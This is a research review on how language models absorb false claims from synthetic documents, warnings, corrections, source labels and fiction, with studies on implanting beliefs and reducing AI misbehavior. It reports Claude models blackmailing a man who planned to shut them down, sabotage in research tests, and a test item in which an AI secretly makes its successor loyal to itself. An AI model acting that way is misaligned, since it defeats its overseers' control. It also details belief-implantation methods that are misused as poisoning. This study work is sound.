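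Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Some claims were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or invented versions of recent events. The researchers say a model "believes" a false claim when its answers fit that claim rather than the true one in many settings. To test for this, they asked about the claim directly, set tasks that depended on it, such as programming a smart oven, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

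The method usually worked, though less reliably for blatantly false claims. For most claims, 2,000 to 10,000 documents were enough. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense.

### Warnings at the top of every document

Slocum and colleagues then marked the documents as false. In one version, each document began with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also summarized the false account and identified the untrue parts. They also tried a more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

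The warnings weakened the model's belief only in the blatantly false claims. They had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, and making them more conspicuous did not help. Warnings in synthetic conversations, at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply, gave the same result. But when the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and answered that the document was false. In the argument by analogy, these results support the premise that models can interpret refutations, but count against the premise that the interpretation affects what they store.

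The exception for blatant falsehoods probably reflects what the model had learned before finetuning. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false answer before finetuning explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims in how strongly the model believed them afterward. Pretraining text contains much about gravity that contradicts an inverse cube law, so belief in that claim was fragile, and a weak additional signal could reduce it.

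By the same reasoning, warnings might also have had some effect on the plausible claims, but the tests were too easy to reveal it. If 10,000 documents are enough to implant a claim and a warning cancels half of each document's influence, 40,000 documents with warnings have the same effect as 20,000 without, which is still more than enough. The experiment rules out the possibility that warnings cancel most of a document's effect, but they could still cancel some of it.

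### Pretending that a claim is true

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did prevent the model from adopting false claims. They finetuned the model on synthetic conversations that each began with a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell a model how to behave. The system prompt contained the false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend that it was true. The assistant's replies then supported the claim, as in the other experiments. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked about the claim, the model no longer gave the false answer, even for plausible claims.

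When they put a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents, it worked less well than the conversations, which prevented belief throughout. The instruction prevented belief in blatantly false claims, and for the others it substantially lowered belief on a test in which the model reads both accounts and picks the more likely one.

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the model that plays roles but not its ordinary answers. This is possible, but the training loss suggests a simpler explanation. If the model gives "450" a probability of 1 percent after "Bake the cake at", and the document continues with "450", the gradient on that token's score is 0.01 − 1, or −0.99. If a system prompt has already said that cakes bake at 450°F and asked the model to play along, the probability might be 90 percent, and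 the gradient is only −0.10. The model would then have produced almost the same reply anyway, so training on it changes little.

This would also explain why a general warning fails. It doesn't reveal what the document will claim, so the claim is as surprising as before and the gradient stays large. The claim-specific warning does reveal it, but the model probably had to predict the words of that warning too, so it could have learned the false account from the summary. Researchers could test the explanation with a system prompt that gives the false account as plain fact and doesn't mention pretending. If the model then fails to learn the claim from the conversations, the role isn't what prevents the learning.

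### Editing the gradient

In *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), the independent researcher Joshua Penman tested warnings again in a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Penman used two sets of about 10,000 documents from a study by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who call the failure of such warnings "negation neglect". One set says that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other describes an invented dentist in Portland. In the annotated version, strongly worded statements (one example is 66 words long) before and after each document say that its contents are untrue.

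He also ran much shorter tests on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, each described in a paragraph and five paraphrases. After training, the model answered questions about the claims without seeing any document. An answer counted as resisting a claim if it was coherent and treated the claim as false.

| Training | Ed Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
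| Documents without annotations | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with annotations | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No annotations, gradient edited to mark fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| No annotations, gradient edited to mark a planted test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The annotations made almost no difference. The drop from 30 percent to zero for the dentist may not mean that they did harm, because the 30 percent is uncertain by 20 points either way. Penman also tested the models every five steps during the two long runs and found that annotations did little to slow the drift toward the claims. This makes it less likely that Slocum and colleagues missed a large effect because they used so many documents.

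Under the strict scoring, a model that made up opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as having absorbed the claim, even if it never said that the dentist existed. Many chat models go along with a question's assumptions, and Penman gives no resistance rate for Qwen3-8B before training. The low figures may therefore overstate how much the model learned from the documents, but this doesn't affect the comparison between documents with and without annotations.

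The last two rows of the table show the effect of Penman's own method. He trained a set of small networks, which he calls Goggles, to alter the gradient during finetuning. They take the model's activations and the ordinary gradient at each token as input, and add a correction before each parameter update. To train them, he put a document in the model's prompt with a note that it was fictional, and recorded the model's answers to questions about the document. He then finetuned a copy of the model on the document without the note, with Goggles in place, and adjusted Goggles to bring the copy's answers closer to the recorded ones. He repeated this for about 4,000 invented subjects, and added unrelated questions on which the answers should stay the same. The trained Goggles also worked on documents that were not used to train them.

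The method had little effect on other knowledge. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error, and answers about real facts related to the invented subjects hardly changed. However, the method has only been shown to work with LoRA on one 8-billion-parameter model, and it fails if the finetuning uses smaller steps than the ones Goggles were trained with.

These results show that a model can store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, so annotations don't fail because the model lacks capacity. But that information comes from whoever chooses which documents to pass through Goggles, not from the documents themselves, and Goggles would presumably mark a true document as fiction too. Goggles therefore resemble Gold's informant, who supplies a label from outside the text, more than a reader who understands a refutation. Penman got similar results, at least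 90 percent resistance on both long runs, by training the model directly on answers that called the claims fictional while it learned from the documents. In both methods, the researcher specifies what the model should say when asked about the claim, which the annotations never do.

### Why the warnings have so little effect

Penman asks whether the warnings fail because they make up too few of the tokens. The general warning that Slocum and colleagues used is 16 words long, roughly 4 percent of a typical document. Its share of the training signal is probably even smaller, because a model that has seen the same sentence a few hundred times can predict it almost perfectly. The sentence then adds almost nothing to the loss, while the varied details of the false account still add to it.

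The share of tokens can't be the main reason, though. Longer warnings worked no better than short ones, and the pretence instruction worked better than a warning that also summarized the claim. Giving the warning more weight would mainly teach the model to produce warnings. To reject the claim when a user asks about it later, the model has to apply the warning in a conversation where it doesn't appear, and no term in the loss rewards that.

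The words of the claim carry over more easily to contexts without the warning. Training on "Sheeran won the 100 metres" raises the score of "Sheeran" in contexts that have just mentioned the Olympic final. Because the same parameters produce the scores everywhere, some of that increase remains when the warning is missing. The model could in principle learn to predict the claim only after a warning, but every document in the run that makes the claim also carries the warning. The run therefore contains no text about the same race in which "Sheeran" would be the wrong prediction. The only opposing evidence is what the model learned in pretraining, which is strong against false claims about gravity but weak against false claims about methane in Roman concrete.

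The meaningless tag in the standard method supports this explanation. It also precedes every synthetic document and none of the web pages. Slocum and colleagues found that the tag made the model much less likely to bring up the claim unprompted, but hardly affected its answer when they asked about the claim. A phrase at the start of a document thus seems to control when the model brings up a subject, but to have much less influence on what it says. If a warning works like the tag, its meaning doesn't affect what the model learns.

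Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found parameter settings at which a model has learned the documents and still treats the claim as false, but these settings are unstable, so further finetuning moves the model away from them. This would explain why Goggles have to correct the gradient throughout the run.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model finetuned on one false fact still internally represents other false facts as false, so finetuning probably doesn't simply make a model accept false claims in general. Slocum and colleagues found that changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared had little effect, so the authority of the sources doesn't seem to matter much either.

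### Text that states the truth instead

A correction can also state the truth without repeating the falsehood. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared the two kinds of text using a rumor about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, and had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

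The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. They trained three models per condition and asked each one 12 questions about the fires. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The posts made up less than 2 percent of the training tokens.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of charges |
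|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people for arson, so the false claim about arrests also appeared without that number. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts to vary the number and the wording independently. When the posts said "arrests for arson", 58 percent of answers claimed there had been arrests if the number was 24, and 67 percent did if it was 183. When the posts mentioned charges instead, no answers claimed there had been arrests, whichever number was used. A fact-check that corrected only the number would therefore have left the false claim in place.

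Models trained on the corrected posts made far fewer arrest claims than models trained on the false ones, but this doesn't show that correction works as negative evidence. The models trained on corrected posts had never trained on the false ones, and the model didn't make the arrest claim before training, so there was no error to remove. The comparison shows that a model learns roughly what is in its training text. It learns even accurate text imprecisely. The corrected posts led to as many wrong charge counts as the false ones, often 14 instead of 24, because a model that had hardly mentioned charges before training now mentioned them and got the number wrong.

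Corrections in the prompt had a much clearer effect. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models trained on false posts four further questions, which explained the difference between the kinds of legal action. The models did not claim arson arrests in any of their 12 answers. They could use the correction when it was in the prompt, just as the Llama model could recognize a warning.

### Correcting a model that has learned a falsehood

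In a separate study, Tian and Rizoiu did correct some models after teaching them something false. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then continued training some models on text that didn't mention those countries and others on the true statements.

Further training on text that never mentioned the countries did not make the models less likely to answer with the false capitals. In one version of the experiment, the models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 afterwards. This is expected given the training loss. The absence of "Berlin" counts as evidence against "Berlin" only where the model was likely to predict that word, and a text that never mentions France has no such place. Indirect negative evidence about a claim therefore requires texts on the same subject with different content.

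The models learned to prefer the true capital from the true statements, without any text saying that Berlin was the wrong answer. After 2,048 updates, they preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of comparisons. This works like preemption in the example of Canberra and Sydney.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models would use the restored facts. In their game Guess the Capital, a fixed program tries to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" With the corrected models, the program picked the right card in 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. With models that had the same amount of training but learned true statements throughout, it picked correctly in 88.4 percent.

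In Tian and Rizoiu's study, correcting the models broke their decisions. The models had found the right card in 81 to 94 percent of games before the correction, while they still had the false capitals. Tian and Rizoiu instead conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. The false capitals didn't cause the bad decisions, since the program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. After the correction, the models could barely answer the questions, saying "true" about half the time whether or not it was right.

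The damage seems to depend on the earlier false training, because models without it were not damaged by the same correction. One possible reason is that the researchers had replaced every true statement about these capitals with a false one and then reversed every replacement, which may have disrupted whatever the model uses to answer questions about groups of cities. In another version, true statements stayed in the text beside the false ones, as they usually would on the web. Those models found the right card in 88.8 percent of games before correction and 82.7 percent after. Each version had three runs of one small model, so the safest conclusion is that true statements reliably change the answer to a direct question. Researchers should test separately whether the model can use that answer.

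### Claims paired with corrections

Developers can combine the falsehood, the label and the truth in a single training example. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 false claims that fact-checkers had examined with corrections. They finetuned four chat models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of 5 percent these pairs and 95 percent ordinary questions with true answers.

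The models' average score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent. The models also rejected 76.0 percent of 200 false claims that were not in the training examples, up from 45.8 percent. Raza and colleagues call the method immunization because small doses of labeled falsehood teach the model to resist other falsehoods.

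Unlike a document with a warning, these examples show the model how to respond to a false claim. That probably explains most of why the results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues and of Penman. The examples are also closer to direct negative evidence than an ordinary fact-check is, although the model still didn't make the error itself.

The results don't show whether the models learned to recognize false claims or only to reject claims. Every claim in the special training examples was false, as were all 200 test claims, so a model that rejected everything would have fitted the training examples perfectly and scored 100 percent on the test. A habit of rejecting claims could also raise the TruthfulQA score, because the truthful answer to many of its questions is to deny a myth. When Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims, it rejected 62 percent of false claims about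 politics and 69 percent of those about science. They see this as a sign that the model had learned general features of misinformation, but a habit of rejecting claims would transfer between subjects just as well.

To settle this, they would have to test how often the models reject true claims. If immunization raised that rate by 30 points as well, the models would be no better at telling true from false. Raza and colleagues name excessive refusal as a risk but report no such test. They also didn't compare their models with ones finetuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain may not come from the false claims.

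In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in a related setting. They gave models simulated tools, such as one for making payments, and messages that requested an action. They finetuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action, then tested them on real scams and misleading instructions. The control models were trained only on genuine notices.

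When the models first had to rate a message's credibility, the training lowered the share of attacks they acted on from 97 to 27 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99 to 16 percent for Gemma-2-9B. It also lowered the share of genuine requests they carried out, from 99.5 to 96.6 percent for Llama and from 99.3 to 83.9 percent for Gemma. After the training, Llama was about 21 times as likely to hold back from an attack as from a genuine request, but Gemma was only about five times as likely. Both models had learned to tell attacks from genuine requests, but Gemma had also become less likely to act on messages in general.

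Without the rating step, the drawback almost disappeared, but so did much of the protection. Llama then acted on 71 percent of the attacks and Gemma on 44 percent. Warnings in the prompt had a similar drawback. One reduced the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29 to 7 percent, but also reduced the share of genuine requests it carried out from 89 to 48 percent.

Kanaan and colleagues included as many genuine notices as false ones, which encouraged the models to tell them apart. Raza and colleagues included no true claims in the same format, so the side effect could well be larger in their models. The problem resembles that of a child who takes every rephrasing as a correction. Feedback that only accompanies errors doesn't show the learner which sentences or claims are fine.

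### Retracted research

Scientific retractions are a natural case because ordinary training text contains both the claim and its withdrawal. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 widely discussed studies that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. The model was asked to assess the quality of each study 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave relatively high scores to 190 of the studies.

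The request was for an assessment of quality, so the model might have left out retractions that it could have identified if asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models incorrectly answered no in 82 to 88 percent of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

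When Thelwall supplied the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, the models falsely reported only 28 retractions, or less than 0.1 percent. They had therefore learned something from retraction notices, or from news about them, rather than guessing, but only for a small share of the retracted articles.

Findings from retracted papers also appear as facts in the output of language models. Thelwall told Retraction Watch, in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, that ChatGPT had reported some of them as true, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example from the open model OLMo-3-7B. All of these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a chatbot with web access could look up the retraction.

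Retractions are a harder and less informative test than the warnings in the finetuning experiments. The notice usually stands apart from the article, and many more papers cite the original than mention its withdrawal. Some notices may also have appeared after a model's training cutoff. A model that repeats a retracted finding may therefore never have trained on the notice, may not have connected it with the article, or may have connected the two and still treated the finding as true. Only the last would be the failure that Slocum and colleagues observed, in which the warning and the claim were in the same document.

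### From finetuning to pretraining

Synthetic document finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the finetuned models already understood what a warning meant. If they didn't use that understanding, a model early in pretraining, which is still learning what "false" means, is unlikely to do better with the same documents.

But apart from the warning, a synthetic document supports the claim from beginning to end, with invented experts, statistics and consequences, while most of a fact-check usually explains why the claim is wrong and what is true instead. A model trained on fact-checks gets positive evidence for the truth, which is what changed the answers about capital cities. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman trained a model on such text, so their results apply more directly to novels and hoaxes with a disclaimer than to debunking.

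The surrounding text also differs between these experiments and pretraining. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents in each run concerned a single claim, and none of the synthetic ones contradicted it. The model sometimes raised the claim in unrelated conversations, even with the tag and the web pages meant to prevent this. In pretraining, a myth makes up a tiny part of the text, and pages that state the truth appear alongside those that repeat it. Predicting the myth on a page that states the truth increases the model's loss, so training pushes the model to learn which contexts the myth appears in.

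Labels also vary more in pretraining. In a finetuning run where every synthetic document has the same warning, learning what false claims have in common doesn't help the model predict the text. Pretraining text labels some claims and not others, so a model that could tell in advance which claims people deny would predict the text better. Finetuning on one claim at a time can't show whether models learn to do this.

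These differences mostly suggest that finetuning exaggerates how much harm a labeled falsehood does in pretraining, but nobody has measured by how much. To measure this, researchers could pretrain small models on texts that differ only in their refutations, as others have done for sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh". But models that small might never understand "This is false" well enough for the label to have any effect.

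## What models learn from fiction and from marks of a source's reliability

People who have found several errors in a newspaper trust its next story less. A language model might learn something similar in pretraining, because text from an unreliable source is a poor guide to what other texts say. A model could not learn this from the finetuning runs with warnings, because nothing in those runs contradicted the documents that carried the warning.

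### A tag that proves reliable

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built training text with one reliable and one unreliable source. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases. Some training examples were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for the definition's source.

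In the first stage of training, 1,000 people had definitions with a reliable tag, and the answers about them always agreed with the definitions. Another 1,000 had definitions with an unreliable tag, and the answers about them never agreed. For example, a definition with an unreliable tag might say that abc was Socrates, while separate examples said that abc lived in the UK. The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying only on definitions with the reliable tag.

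In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new people, 320 with each tag, but on no questions. The researchers then asked about these people and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The model did better on people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant. They show it only in graphs, averaged over 20 runs with new tags and aliases each time. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model got fewer answers right, but the gap between the tags was wider.

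The model must have learned about the sources, because the two stages had no people or aliases in common. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, and the model learned to predict the words of both kinds equally well, differing only in how it used them. The researchers also tested less reliable tags. When each tag appeared with as many right definitions as wrong ones, the model ignored the tags, as a model trained on the imaginary corpus with random labels should. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a right definition with the unreliable one.

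The formula for a single training step suggests how a tag could do this. Its factor $K$ measures how much a change in one context carries over to another. Suppose that training on a definition raises the score of "Darwin" after the alias "bgn" by 0.5. If 40 percent of that increase carries over to questions about bgn when the tag is reliable, but only 20 percent when it is unreliable, "Darwin" gains 0.2 with the reliable tag and 0.1 with the unreliable one, even though the model has learned both definitions equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that the tag affects carry-over in this way. After the first stage, they computed gradients for definitions and questions about people the model had not yet trained on. The gradients for a definition and its questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag.

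They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations recorded while it answered questions about an alias. The probe could not identify which tag the alias had been defined with. So the model probably doesn't recall the source when it answers, and the tag probably has its effect during training.

Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable only at a billion parameters. It mostly required the name to come last in the definition, and it weakened when each update averaged over more examples. On direct questions about names, models did better with definitions whose tag they had not seen before than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this result, which reversed when they trained on everything in one stage. They also found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so the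 effect doesn't depend on earlier pretraining.

In a variation directly relevant to refutations, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags, so the model could have learned what the tags meant only from pretraining. The model learned more from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on attributes such as the person's country. A plain denial can thus reduce what a model learns from a sentence, at least as measured by the most direct question.

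### Famous names in false documents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether credibility matters in more realistic text. They had a language model revise the synthetic documents for their false claims in four ways. The finetuned models believed the claims just as strongly whether the documents cited only real, well-known experts and institutions, cited invented but believable ones, or cited none. Belief fell somewhat on some tests when everyday words replaced technical terms, but that revision often made the documents more generic too, so the cause is unclear.

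The two findings are compatible. The model with the tags had trained on 1,000 cases in which trusting the unreliable tag led to wrong predictions. Pretraining may contain no comparable lesson about experts' names, since people who are wrong can also quote a Harvard professor. The tags also competed within one model, whereas Slocum and colleagues compared separate models. Each of those models trained on so many consistent documents that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, as with the warnings. A more sensitive test would train one model on two conflicting claims, one with credible sources and one without, and see which it adopts.

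### Putting the source in front of the text

Ordinary pretraining leaves out the addresses of web pages, which identify their sources. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives a reason to include them. The researchers trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge the models stored. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one bit per parameter. Adding seven tokens of junk for every useful one cut the capacity for useful knowledge to a twentieth of that. When the researchers kept the junk but put the same special token before every useful text, as a stand-in for "wikipedia.org", the capacity was half what it had been without junk.

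Nobody told the model what the token meant. But the useful text differed from the junk in how often its facts were repeated, not in whether they were true. The model would have given the same priority to a source that repeated the same falsehoods a hundred times. The token also matters less for common facts, because at 1,000 repetitions the junk reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3 even without the token.

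Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. They put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before every document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. They computed the loss only on the document's text, not on the domain name. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. A model trained without the labels averaged 55.7 percent after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

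The labels also affected the model's answers to common-sense questions. It scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 54.7 percent with no address. The model had evidently learned that correct answers are more likely on some sites than on others. But it may just have learned to imitate each site, mistakes included, without treating 4chan's claims as less reliable. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and found that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

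Other studies disagree about which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a larger gain from web addresses. Training with them on 60 billion tokens matched training without them on 100 billion. The paper reports no gain from topic labels or scores for educational quality. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained, and that combining two helpful kinds of label brings no further gain.

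Training with labels can also weaken a model. When Gao and colleagues left out the final stage of training on plain documents, their model scored 28.8 percent on a set of hard science questions given without an address, compared with 42.7 percent for the ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to study the problem. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. When the source is always given, learning the signs of an unreliable text improves a model's predictions less, but users' questions come without labels.

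These studies mostly measured general ability, so they give little evidence on whether a model learns fewer false claims from sites that are often wrong. The closest evidence is a score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. The labels raised it from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but training the ordinary model on 80 billion more tokens raised it nearly as much, to 37.8 percent.

### What a story can teach

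A model can learn from fiction even though novelists don't expect readers to believe their stories. From the Sherlock Holmes stories, it can learn facts about the world, such as that Baker Street is in London, and facts about the stories, such as that Holmes plays the violin. It can also learn how a clever detective talks and acts, and do the same when a prompt gives it the role of a detective.

A fiction marker is a reason to doubt that a story's events happened, but not to doubt that a detective might act like Holmes. The pretence instruction and Penman's edited gradients can keep a model from treating a fictional claim as true outside the story, but those experiments tested claims, not behavior. The same methods might not keep a model from adopting a character's behavior.

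Descriptions of a character can make its behavior easier to learn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on hundreds of questions and answers about invented chatbots, with no examples of how the chatbots talked. One chatbot, Axolotl, was described as using words that begin with vowels. The researchers then trained the finetuned model, and another that had not been trained on the descriptions, on answers with more and more such words. The model trained on the descriptions learned the behavior more strongly.

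### Stories about AIs that behave well

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the many science fiction stories about AIs behaving badly had affected Anthropic's Claude models. In one of the company's tests, the model learns from emails that a man plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models often blackmailed him. The researchers think Claude took the unfamiliar situation for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

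To change these expectations, the researchers generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. They took a model that had only been pretrained and finetuned it on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one finetuned only on the transcripts.

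In a larger experiment, researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a set of documents about the constitution. Many showed an AI getting through an ordinary but difficult conversation, while the narrator described what it was thinking and why. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

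The drop to 19 percent came from stories and documents together, so the factor of 1.3 to 3 is a better measure of what the stories contributed. Even that factor may partly reflect the extra text, because Kutasov and colleagues found that adding more documents about the constitution also lowered the blackmail rate. They don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. The results also don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples could reduce it whatever the cause was.

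A model can also learn about a character without fully taking on the role. After training on the constitution, the model answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks.

### Changing what pretraining says about AI

Removing text about AI from pretraining is a more direct way to test its influence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including text about characters such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs did the wrong thing in one model's documents and the right thing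 in the other's. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and left out the rest.

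| Training text | Bad option chosen, situations covered | Bad option chosen, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behavior had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the examples didn't cover and persisted after further training on chat and safety examples. After that training, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

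The ordinary model's 45 percent is harder to interpret, because guessing gives 50 percent on a question with two options and this model was also the most inclined to pick an option by its position. It may have had no clear expectation of how an AI behaves, rather than an expectation that it behaves badly. But bad examples can teach bad behavior. When Tice and colleagues added them only in a short final stage, where they made up half the text, the model chose the bad option 74 percent of the time, and 68 percent in situations the documents didn't cover.

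The filter removed news and research about AI along with science fiction, so its effect can't be credited to fiction alone. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only stories. One set contained 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories featuring a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Neither set worked nearly as well as the synthetic documents. A model prompted to act as the virtuous character did better than the ordinary model, but this comparison is weak because the prompted model had trained on filtered text, which lowered the rate by itself.

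The researchers suggest several reasons why the stories had so little effect. Much of a novel concerns scenery, plot and other characters, the stories had lower stakes than the test, and the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. None of these reasons depends on the stories being fiction. Kutasov and colleagues got results from far less text, using more capable models and stories centered on the AI's own decisions.

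Neither study presented the same events once as fiction and once as fact, so neither can show whether a fiction marker weakens what a model learns about behavior. A marker evidently doesn't prevent the learning, since clearly fictional stories changed how Claude models behaved in the tests. The models need not have mistaken the stories for reports, because a model could represent an AI as invented and still use the story to predict how an AI would act. False facts in a story are a different risk, and Anthropic did not rely on the trained model to filter them out. The researchers asked Claude to avoid detailed claims about the real world when it generated the training documents, some of which were stories, because inaccuracies could cause the trained model to hallucinate.

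## How a distinction between true and false could arise from unlabelled text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Yet simple probes can often separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. It is not obvious why a model would learn this distinction without being directly rewarded for it.

### Truth as a means of prediction

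A language model trained only to predict text might predict it better by keeping track of what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, in reply to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Shanahan had argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no notion of truth, because it only models which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann say this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but needs accurate beliefs about companies to make a profit. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to evolution, which selects for reproduction and has still produced creatures that are right about many things.

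This shows that a model could track truth, not that it does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some tasks put little pressure on accuracy, and they consider the question largely empirical. (Later training is a different matter, since human ratings can reward truthfulness directly, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out.)

A model might also predict text well by keeping track of what people say. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that a probe could mistake for truth, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. Their concern is with probes, but it applies equally to the argument from prediction. If a writer thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, that belief predicts their next sentence better than the truth does.

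Predicting text favours true answers more when few people have written about the question. Hardly anyone has written down the sum of 4,817 and 2,956, for example, so a model can't repeat a common answer. It has to calculate 7,773, because a careful writer would give that answer. The argument from prediction is therefore strongest for claims that people can calculate or check, and weakest for popular misconceptions, where refutations would be most useful.

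### Truthful and untruthful writers

If the writer matters so much, a model should predict text better if it can infer who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposed that models infer a writer's beliefs and aims from the text so far and use them to predict the rest. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to truth. Its persona hypothesis is that truthful sources share features, such as formality and agreement on certain facts, which let a model group them together, and that a model can group untruthful sources in the same way. When the model recognizes the truthful group, or persona, it continues the text truthfully, even on a subject it has not seen that source discuss.

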